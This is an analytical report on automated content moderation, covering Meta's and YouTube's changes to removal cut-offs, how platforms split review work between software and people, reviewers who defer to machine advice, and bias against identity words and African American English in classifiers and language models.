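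A classifier can also lose its calibration when violations become more common. This matters for judging Meta's response to Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. According to the Oversight Board, Meta lowered its cut-offs under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence, for posts in any language from Israel and Gaza. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta lowered the cut-off for offensive content from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

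If the scores were accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 80% would mean that Meta considered a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation. At 40% it would be two-thirds as bad, and at 25% a third as bad. But a Meta spokesperson said the cut-off was lowered because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That can justify a lower cut-off even if Meta's view of how bad each error is stayed the same, because scores learned in peacetime would then be too low. By Bayes' rule, if the overall odds of a violation double, the odds for a post with any given score double too. A score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, 40% to odds of 2 to 3, and 25% to odds of 1 to 3. Violations would therefore have had to become about six times as common to justify lowering the cut-off from 80% to 40%, and about 12 times as common to justify lowering it to 25%. The spokesperson's explanation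 depends on an increase that large, which a war could cause.

The lower cut-offs were still in place on 11 December, when the Oversight Board was considering a video of dead and injured people, including children, at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed the video from Instagram, and an automated system had rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers were highly confident of a violation. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, the Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a preference for removing posts that condemn or document possible war crimes. Under the rule, this means that a war makes wrongful removals more harmful, as well as missed violations. Journalists had little access to Gaza, so witnesses' posts were harder to replace. The case is weaker evidence about the cut-off itself, because a post with such a high score might also have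 been removed under the old one.

### What happened when reviewers went home

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic left few reviewers available in the spring of 2020, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what they could handle or let the software remove more videos by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that the company chose the second option, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed.

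| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and the appeal numbers from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube said removals more than doubled, but the later total is 1.9 times the earlier one.

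The second quarter had 159,000 more appeals than the first and about 120,000 more reinstatements. If the usual kinds of removal drew the same appeals as before, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. The extra removals were therefore probably much less accurate than the usual ones, as expected when a platform starts acting on posts that a person would previously have checked.

These figures do not measure the error rate for all removals, because users appealed fewer than 3% of them. YouTube had also mostly stopped giving strikes, penalties that can eventually lead to users losing their channels, for videos that no person had reviewed. This made each wrongful removal less harmful, which is a sound reason to accept more of them. It also gave users less reason to appeal, so the appeals may understate the rise in wrongful removals.

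YouTube moderated violent extremism and child safety most strictly, deliberately accepting lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled. They included innocent dares and challenges that the software wrongly flagged as dangerous to children.

At Facebook, some kinds of enforcement fell instead. According to Gizmodo (2020), the company acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, the number of pieces it acted on for child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about a million to fewer than half a million. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company relied heavily on people in these areas to review posts and to improve the software that finds copies of banned material. A shortage of reviewers could therefore reduce automatic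 removals as well.

The self-injury figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Facebook had acted on five million pieces in the last quarter of 2019, and most of the decline came before the second quarter of 2020, although the company did not send its reviewers home until March. Action against child exploitation on Facebook itself rose during the pandemic, from 8.6 million pieces to 9.5 million. The Instagram figures are better evidence that reviewers mattered. As enforcement recovered in the third quarter, action against self-injury content there rose from 277,400 pieces to 1.3 million, and action against child exploitation rose from 481,000 to a million, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Better software may also have contributed to that recovery.

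By contrast, Facebook acted on 9.6 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second, an increase Rosen attributed to better automated detection. It is unknown how many of the additional removals were mistakes. Facebook could not always offer appeals in the second quarter, and it did not calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence. It still acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter, so the increase was not just a result of the first months without reviewers.

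The effect of losing reviewers depends on how a platform handles the posts that nobody has time to check. Wrongful removals rise if software acts on those posts, and violations stay up for longer if the posts wait for review.

### Meta's change of course in 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved towards fewer removals. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. For less serious violations, Meta would mostly wait for a user to report a post before acting.

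Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then raised the cut-offs of its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. The table shows the results alongside the prevalence (estimated share of views) of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

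| Period | What Meta reported about mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | about 0.09% | More violating posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
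| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |

The 50% and 75% figures are reductions in mistakes in the United States since late 2024. The "more than 90%" that Meta reported for the third quarter is Facebook's worldwide precision, not a reduction in mistakes.

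A platform can also reduce its wrongful removals by removing less. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company estimates the number of wrongful removals by combining the volume of removals with their precision, separately for each type of violation where it has enough data. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrongful, it makes 150 wrongful removals. If it then removes only 500 posts and 15% are still wrongful, that number falls to 75, although its removals are no more accurate.

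Removals did fall sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Engadget also notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% reduction.

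Judging by Meta's own figures, much of the improvement seems to have come from removing less content. If the wrongful share of removals fell from at most 20% to about 10%, it halved at best, so a 75% cut in mistakes would require the number of removals to fall by at least half too. This is only a rough check, because the 75% is for the United States, the other figures appear to be worldwide, and the December estimate excludes spam attacks. Users whose harmless posts stay up still benefit, whether the software became more accurate or just removed less.

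Several changes besides the cut-offs affected these results. In January, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had banned. Leaving such a post up no longer counts as a missed violation, so removals could fall without any increase in measured prevalence. Switching off a classifier also differs from raising its cut-off, because it stops even the removal of posts scored as most likely to break the rules. A bug, which Meta says it has fixed, reduced Facebook's removals for organised hate in the first quarter.

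Meta also changed how it labelled samples. It attributed a rise in adult nudity on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 to better measurement and said that views of such content had not increased. In the third quarter, nudity and violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed these rises largely to new training and procedures for labellers. The near-tripling of violent content on Facebook during 2025 is therefore hard to interpret, because much of it may come from labellers counting posts that earlier labellers would not have counted. Bullying on Facebook had also risen slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, but Meta attributed that rise to a burst of such posts in March.

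The clearest evidence of a trade-off is Meta's explanation for the second quarter. The company said that its changes to reduce mistakes had increased violent content on Facebook, and that it had since taken steps to limit the increase. Meta had no obvious reason to blame its own policy if it could have cited another cause. Later in the year, Meta credited adjusted detection software with lowering the prevalence of violent content from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, while the rate of mistakes stayed steady apart from the bug. The software may really have improved, but Meta's worldwide average is too broad to rule out more wrongful removals of violent content in particular.

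To measure the effect of the cut-off alone, Meta would have to apply the old and new cut-offs to the same posts, under the same rules and with the same labellers. It could do this with posts it has already scored.

Meta is still stricter with teenagers, hiding bullying and some other harmful content from them before anyone reports it. This fits the cut-off rule if the same insult does more harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult.

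### How a removal changes later behaviour

So far the rule has treated each post separately, but deleting a post may also affect what its author and other people write next. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines this using 412 million comments that US adults posted on Facebook in summer 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The classifier studied looks for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off unless readers chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and sent their authors a warning.

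Comments just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, but Facebook treats them differently. A sudden change in users' later behaviour at that score is therefore probably due to the difference in treatment. User reports could still get a lower-scoring comment deleted, and other systems could keep a higher-scoring one up, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. If crossing the cut-off made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.1 per user, a deletion would be estimated to reduce later violations by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This method is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

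In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting a comment reduced the number of later comments by about 13, compared with about 28 later comments in similar threads just below the cut-off. It also reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the cut-off. Most of that reduction remained when the researchers excluded the original author's comments, so other people in the thread also broke the rules less. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

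Deletion also changed how commenters behaved. In the week after a first offence, people whose comment Facebook had deleted wrote about 4.6 fewer posts and comments than they otherwise would have, against an average of 13. Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, against an average of 0.23. Over 28 days, the drop in posts and comments was no longer statistically significant, but Facebook still hid or deleted 0.19 fewer of their comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without driving them away from commenting.

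The 28-day figure, however, includes the first week, when about 60% of the reduction occurred. The evidence that deterrence continued after that week is therefore weaker, especially since the longer follow-up covers fewer users. The study also counted a comment as rule-breaking only if Facebook's systems acted on it, so someone who learned to disguise threats from the classifier would look the same as someone who had stopped making them.

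Hiding comments had no significant effect on either the people who wrote them or the threads. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the same result from two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first trial, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them, which reduced views of such comments by just 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid any that Perspective rated 0.70 or higher for toxicity. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but people did not visit the site more often, write more or post less offensive content. The trials were large enough to detect very small changes.

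Hiding content still spares readers from seeing it, which may be reason enough to do it. Hiding probably fails to deter authors because they do not know that their content was hidden, whereas Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments. Neither study tested a warning without a deletion, so the warning may have caused most of the deterrent effect.

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If deleting a violation also prevents about 0.2 later violations by its author, as in the 28-day estimate, *m* rises by a fifth and the cut-off falls to about 0.45. In a short thread, where a deletion prevents almost one further violation, it falls to about 0.34. But the researchers did not check which of the deleted comments broke the rules. Some of the people who wrote less in the following week had presumably done nothing wrong, and their silence adds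 to the harm of a wrongful removal, which raises the cut-off again.

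## Dividing the work between machines and people

Platforms typically let software decide on posts with very high or very low scores and send the rest, along with high-stakes cases, to a queue for human review. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks the next post from the queue. The reviewer's decision replaces the software's, and the platform can use it as a label for training. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, quote Meta as saying that it uses every reviewer decision for training.

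### An example with a million posts

Suppose users and classifiers flag 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 900,000 are easy to judge and 100,000 are hard. The software gets 2% of the easy posts and 20% of the hard ones wrong. Reviewers get 3% of the easy posts and 8% of the hard ones wrong, and each handles 400 posts a day.

| | Mistakes on easy posts | Mistakes on hard posts | All mistakes | Reviewers needed |
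|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18,000 | 20,000 | 38,000 (3.8%) | 0 |
| People alone | 27,000 | 8,000 | 35,000 (3.5%) | 2,500 |
| Software on easy posts, people on hard ones | 18,000 | 8,000 | 26,000 (2.6%) | 250 |

Splitting the work between machines and people produces fewer mistakes than using either alone, and needs a tenth of the reviewers that human review alone would. That staffing estimate is probably too low, though. It assumes each reviewer handles 400 posts in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds per post, and people who see only hard posts need more time than people whose queue is mostly easy ones. If each reviewer handled 200 posts a day, the split would need 500 reviewers.

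The example also assumes that the software recognises every hard post. If it recognises only half of them and fills the rest of the queue with easy posts, the total rises to 32,500 mistakes. If it fills the queue at random, the total is 37,700, only slightly fewer than with software alone. With these error rates, the split produces fewer mistakes than people alone only if the software recognises more than about 31% of the hard posts.

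### Mistakes that never reach a person

A classifier might give a hate speech score of 0.97 to a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. The software then removes the post without human review. Because nobody labels the post, the classifier isn't trained on a correction and will probably repeat the mistake.

Lykouris and Weng simulated this problem with two types of post, one of which was harmful 95% of the time. Reviewers always worked on the type with more posts waiting, which was always the other type. In 100,000 rounds they never saw a post of the mostly harmful type, so the software never learned to remove it. Lykouris and Weng then reserved a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time of any type that had too few labels for the software to classify reliably. With this change, the software identified the harmful type early on.

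A platform can also ask people to check a random sample of the posts that software decided alone. In the example above, checking 1% of the easy posts would add 9,000 reviews a day and require about 23 more reviewers. But these reviewers make more mistakes than the software on easy posts. If the mistakes are independent, the reviewers and the software would disagree on about 440 posts, and the software would be wrong on only about 175 of them. Someone would have to review the disagreements again, because otherwise the platform would train its software on the reviewers' mistakes.

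### When the queue grows

Fixed cut-offs send the same kinds of posts to review no matter how long the queue is. In the example, 250 reviewers clear exactly 100,000 posts a day. If a riot doubles the number of hard posts for one day, 100,000 are left over. The backlog never shrinks, because each day brings as many posts as the reviewers can clear. Every later post sent to review waits about a day, by which time most of its audience may have seen it. Fifty extra reviewers would clear the backlog in five days.

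Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. The software estimates how much harm a wrong decision would do during the time that people are likely to view the post. It then compares this with the number of similar posts already waiting, so that as the queue grows, only posts with more at stake are sent for human review. Under this rule, posts of a type that is harmless on average but occasionally very dangerous can take priority over posts of a borderline type that differ little from one another.

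In a simulation where capacity regularly fell from nine reviewers to two, the rule performed almost as well as an idealised benchmark with the same capacity. Five simpler rules that ignored the queue did much worse, and their losses grew the longer posts attracted views. The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each post will attract views. Real reviewers make mistakes, so sending them a post is worth less than the model implies.

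### Letting people choose where software may act

People can also decide in advance which posts to leave to the software. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules for a toxicity classifier, which could then flag a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words. One reason they tried this was that moderators of a Reddit forum had asked them to stop running a version of their classifier there because it raised too many false alarms.

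The experiment used comments from Wikipedia, where the classifier's training examples came from, and from Reddit, where it was much less accurate. On both sites, the classifier's flags were more precise with the rules than without them. One useful rule on Wikipedia was the word "you", because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

On Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, combining the rules with the classifier also worked better than flagging every comment that contained a chosen word, which is how many Reddit moderators use the AutoModerator tool. Lai and colleagues measured mainly precision, and comments that didn't match the rules got no action, so a platform would still need another way to find the toxic comments that the rules missed.

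Some participants also saw a list of the words that the classifier relied on most. They wrote rules faster than people who saw only its predictions, but the rules were no better. On Reddit, their rule sets were less precise than plain keyword rules written by people who had no help from the classifier, probably because the list included a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly, and many participants chose it.

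### Google's pilot

Google has tested language models on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which concerned harmless content. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) ran the company's PaLM 2 model on a random sample of 2,700 English items without letting it affect any decision. The model could have dismissed 41.5% of the queue while passing 95.1% of the violations on to reviewers. About five violations in every 1,000 reports would never have reached them.

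These results are much weaker than those from an earlier test on stored comments. At about the same recall, the model could dismiss 85% to 99% of harmless comments in that test, compared with about 46% of harmless reports in the live queue. The earlier test used a separate prompt for each of four policies and added similar past decisions as examples, while the live system used one simplified prompt for more than 20 policies. A company that planned its staffing from the earlier test would have hired far too few reviewers.

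In a second pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a rule, and reviewers could choose whether to use the highlights. Those who did raised their recall by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11 compared with their own work in the previous two weeks, but they were no faster. Each period covered just over 500 items, and the pilot had no comparison group without highlights, so practice, motivation or an easier mix of posts could explain part of the gain.

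On the stored comments, a model checking the work of Google's reviewers disagreed with 7.4% of their decisions. When the researchers examined 400 of these disagreements, they agreed with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy, and with the reviewer in 43% to 52%. The rest lacked context. The researchers were not trained reviewers, but the near-even split suggests that a platform should send disputed posts to another person instead of automatically accepting either decision.

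### Reviewers who follow the machine

Thomas and colleagues warn that help from a model may push reviewers to agree with it. In the invented example, the software is wrong on 20,000 hard posts. If reviewers saw its verdicts and accepted half of the wrong ones, they would make at least 10,000 mistakes on hard posts, compared with 8,000 without help.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how the form of advice affects the way people report illegal posts. They asked 450 people living in Germany to report such posts and choose the section of German criminal law that applied. A third worked without help, a third saw one suggested section with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several sections. Everyone who had help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

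| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in accuracy when the advice was right could be due to chance, and the evidence for the difference in time is borderline. The difference when the advice was wrong is much clearer. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech, misled far more people than suggestions that had nothing to do with the post.

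If these figures are taken at face value, a single suggestion works better than arguments for and against when the advice is wrong less than about one time in seven. In the invented example, the software errs on 2% of the easy posts, so a single suggestion would give better results there. But reviewers would see the hard posts, where the software errs 20% of the time and the arguments for and against would do slightly better.

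Participants who had either kind of help did not write better reasons for their reports than those who worked alone. The participants were ordinary users, and professional moderators might be harder to mislead, but there is little evidence from moderators at work. Only one of the 14 sources on moderation and abuse that Gabani examined contained first-hand evidence of how people responded.

### Easy cases and hard cases

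The invented example assumes that every hard post has a right answer, so that mistakes can be counted. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that many hard posts have no single right answer. People from different cultures can reasonably disagree about whether a post is acceptable, and a global platform that enforced one answer as correct would suppress that disagreement. Huang would therefore judge moderation by its accuracy, speed and openness in easy cases, and by the quality of its reasons and whether users can take part in the decision in hard ones. On this view, language models are most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions and finding context for reviewers. Their cost and slowness are drawbacks in easy cases.

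Huang cites the US Supreme Court as evidence that experts disagree, noting that 26 of its 43 free speech decisions over 20 years included dissents. But the court chooses its cases and often picks questions that have already divided lower courts. The figure therefore shows that hard cases exist, but not how common they are on a platform.

Posts can also be hard for different reasons. The picture of a motionless baby that divided Christopher Gray and his auditor at Facebook fits Huang's proposal well, because knowing the rule did not settle the question. Regional slurs were hard for Valera Zaicev's supervisors only because the supervisors did not know the words. A native speaker could have given the right answer, so judging such a decision by its reasons could excuse a plain mistake. Language models make this risk worse because they can write fluent reasons for wrong decisions.

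Both deferral and Huang's proposal depend on recognising hard posts before anyone has reviewed them. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults chose which of two posts was more likely to break a policy like X's, and six language models that reason step by step did the same task. The models tended to produce more reasoning on the comparisons that took people longer. A platform might therefore treat long reasoning as a sign that a post needs human review, although choosing between two posts is a different task from judging one.

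Disagreement between models is another possible sign. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about Bluesky posts, the two researchers who judged those posts often disagreed too.

Neither sign will reliably catch posts that people find easy but software confidently gets wrong, such as those that quote hate to condemn it. For accuracy, the best posts to send to a reviewer are those on which the reviewer is most likely to correct the software, and these are not always the ones that people find hard. If a post divides reviewers evenly, sending it to one of them improves accuracy little. Under Huang's proposal, it should still go to a person if that person can give the user better reasons and a chance to respond, so the platform would pay for some reviews that do not lower its measured error rate.

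## Which speakers and languages bear the mistakes

An overall error rate is an average across users. Software that wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts might spread those mistakes evenly, or it might remove 10% of the harmless posts written by a tenth of its users and none of anyone else's. Moderation also fails people when it misses abuse aimed at them. Platforms remove more of some groups' harmless posts and also less of the abuse those groups receive.

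### Three definitions of fairness

A platform that wants to treat two groups equally could aim for any of these:

- Equal false-positive rates: a harmless post has the same chance of removal whichever group its author belongs to.
- Equal recall: a post that breaks the rules has the same chance of removal in both groups.
- Equal precision: a removed post is equally likely to have broken the rules in both groups.

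All three sound reasonable, but a platform can rarely achieve them together. In this invented example, 10% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's break the rules, and the software has the same precision and recall for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts that break the rules | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct removals | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 889 | 444 |
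| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.99% | 0.47% |

A harmless post is about twice as likely to disappear if its author belongs to group A. To see why, let *v* be the share of a group's posts that break the rules, with *P* for precision and *R* for recall. Correct removals make up *vR* of the group's posts. There are (1 − *P*)/*P* wrongful removals for every correct one, so wrongful removals make up *vR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Dividing by the share of harmless posts, 1 − *v*, gives

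false-positive rate = *v*/(1 − *v*) × *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

If moderation software has the same precision and recall for two groups, its false-positive rates for them match only if the same share of each group's posts breaks the rules or the software never removes a harmless post.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group would replace one inequality with another. If the platform lowered the cut-off for group B until that group's false-positive rate also reached 0.99%, it would remove about 938 of the group's harmless posts. It would also catch more violations, but precision would fall to between 81% and 84%. If it instead raised the cut-off for group A, it would miss more of that group's violations.

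*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) notes that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness. The paper also uses another definition, demographic parity, which requires the same rate of sanctions for each group. The software in the example fails this test too, since it removes 8.9% of group A's posts and 4.4% of group B's.

Many accusations of political bias rest on unequal suspension rates, a lack of demographic parity, because outsiders can count suspensions more easily than they can check whether each one was justified. In *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Users they classed as Trump supporters were much more likely to lose their accounts than those classed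 as Biden supporters. But the Trump supporters had shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when a politically balanced group of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, judged the sites' quality. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have produced unequal suspensions. This does not prove that Twitter was neutral, which researchers could test only if they knew how often it punished people on each side who had broken no rule.

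Groups can also lose different kinds of posts. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021). All three groups in the title reported more removals than other people did. Conservatives' removed posts often broke the platforms' rules, for example by spreading misinformation. Transgender and Black participants more often described losing permitted or borderline posts about their identity or about racism. If those descriptions are accurate, the wrongful removals fell mainly on transgender and Black users. The evidence is self-reported, though, and people may misjudge whether their own posts broke a rule.

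### Identity words and dialect

A classifier can learn to penalise a group without anyone intending it. Words that name minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", appear often in abuse, so they are common among the hateful posts in a training collection. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words of this kind were labelled hate speech. A classifier that flagged every mention of a minority would be right about 85% of those sentences, but it would be wrong far more often in ordinary conversation, where people use the same words to talk about themselves, their friends or the news.

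Dixon and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and built 77,000 artificial sentences to measure it. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "she be working" means that she usually works. In the datasets they studied, text with signs of the dialect was more likely to be labelled offensive, so classifiers trained on those labels learned to associate the dialect with offensive language. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. At least part of the bias therefore came from labellers misreading harmless posts.

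Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, when developers had known about both problems for years. They took sentences that named a minority, replaced the name with that of the corresponding majority, and compared the two hate scores. In harmless sentences, most minority words raised the score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a sentence from 0.3 to above a cut-off of 0.5. The average for the broader group of LGBTQ words was only 0.05, so pooling all of those words would have hidden most of the increase for "gay".

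The bias did not affect every minority. Words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white", and words for women and Black people raised scores only a little. Amazon's service raised the scores of harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews the most, while OpenAI's showed the least bias overall.

Google's service produced the most extreme result. On ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written sentences, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Even if it caught every hateful sentence, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its recall for antisemitism is high mainly because it flags nearly everything that mentions Jews.

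Relying on identity words also causes the services to miss violations, since people can insult a group without naming it. The services often missed hateful posts about disabled people, and some failed to recognise less common or deliberately misspelled slurs. The services both flagged harmless posts that mentioned LGBTQ people and missed implied insults against them.

Hartmann and colleagues read a set of wrongly flagged posts and found that 6% to 27% of them, depending on the service, were neutral sentences with an identity word. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, accounted for up to 10%, and dialect for 1% to 7%. The figure for dialect depends on how many posts in the collections used it, so it can be low even if the services often flagged those posts and exposed dialect speakers to wrongful removals.

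### What newer language models get wrong

Recent language models seem less easily misled by the mere mention of a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, the set of test sentences by Röttger and colleagues. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because only the group changed, differences in the models' answers could not come from one group having harder sentences.

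On the 96 harmless templates, the differences between groups largely disappeared. Reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, had caused most of the apparent difference in how often the models flagged harmless sentences. People who reclaim a slur therefore still risk a wrongful removal, but the risk for those who simply mention their identity is lower than it was with the older services. The evidence for that improvement comes only from HateCheck's short English sentences, which the models may have seen in training.

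The gap was clearer for the hateful templates. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed 32 of 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against other groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly) above 0.95, so a company that checked only this measure would not have noticed these gaps.

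Wang and Song compared the reasons the models gave for their answers. Hy4 often labeled an attack on women as personal dislike or as aimed at one person, but labeled the same sentence about another group as an attack on the group. This happened in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and caught others. Some of these sentences were ambiguous, such as those that insulted "women like you". But "trans people like you" is ambiguous in the same way, and Hy4 labeled it an attack on the group. The stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but its decisions did differ between groups.

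When Wang and Song gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women remained. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. Detailed rules improved the average results in Majumdar and colleagues' test on Bluesky, but an average can improve without narrowing the gap between groups.

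Dialect remains a problem too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, with the same meaning in each. He asked 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China whether each message was toxic. Eighteen answered "yes" more often for the African American English versions, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to judge those versions angry, by an average of 15.3 points.

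Twenty messages are too few to measure the gap precisely for any one model, and the difference in anger was statistically significant for only nine of the 19 models. Törnberg also added the dialect's features systematically, so the messages may contain more of them than most real posts. Platforms choose their own cut-off for removal, so a message rated "toxic" would not necessarily be removed. But so many models err in the same direction that chance is an unlikely explanation, and switching suppliers probably wouldn't solve the problem.

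A company that tests only for bias against names could easily miss this bias against dialect. In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more employable than people with white names, but all 19 also rated the writers of African American English texts as less employable, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the bias that is easiest to check, names in hiring, while doing little about dialect.

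The bias may also depend on how a platform uses a model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect. The bias was greater when a model compared the two tweets directly than when it rated them separately. Most moderation systems judge posts one at a time, but a system that ranks reported posts by severity compares them. Kondapally reports that further training a model to give both versions the same rating reduces the bias.

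### Bias in people, and a test on Wikipedia

Replacing software with people would not remove these gaps. On a social network for neighbours, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, were more likely to flag posts in which people described being targets of racism than other negative posts. Users also reported these posts more often. If a platform trains its software on those reports, or uses them to decide what reviewers see, the users' bias will affect its decisions even if the software is otherwise unbiased.

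Reviewers may also judge a post by who wrote it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied this on Wikipedia, where volunteers check one another's edits and undo, or "revert", the bad ones. The list of recent edits shows an IP address instead of a username for anyone without an account. These editors cause more than their share of damage, so volunteers watch them closely and may undo their good edits along with the bad ones.

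Wikipedia also has software that estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging. When the score passes a cut-off, a coloured flag appears beside the edit, but volunteers still decide what to do. To isolate the flag's effect, TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits just below and just above these cut-offs on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later used a similar method with Facebook comments.

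| Flag and type of editor | Reverted without the flag | Reverted with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging": no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging": account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging": no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging": account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, volunteers were two to three times as likely to undo an edit by someone without an account as one by a registered editor. At the "likely damaging" cut-off, the flag reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to under 6. The gap narrowed because the flag drew attention to registered editors whom volunteers would otherwise have trusted. People without accounts also had more of their edits undone.

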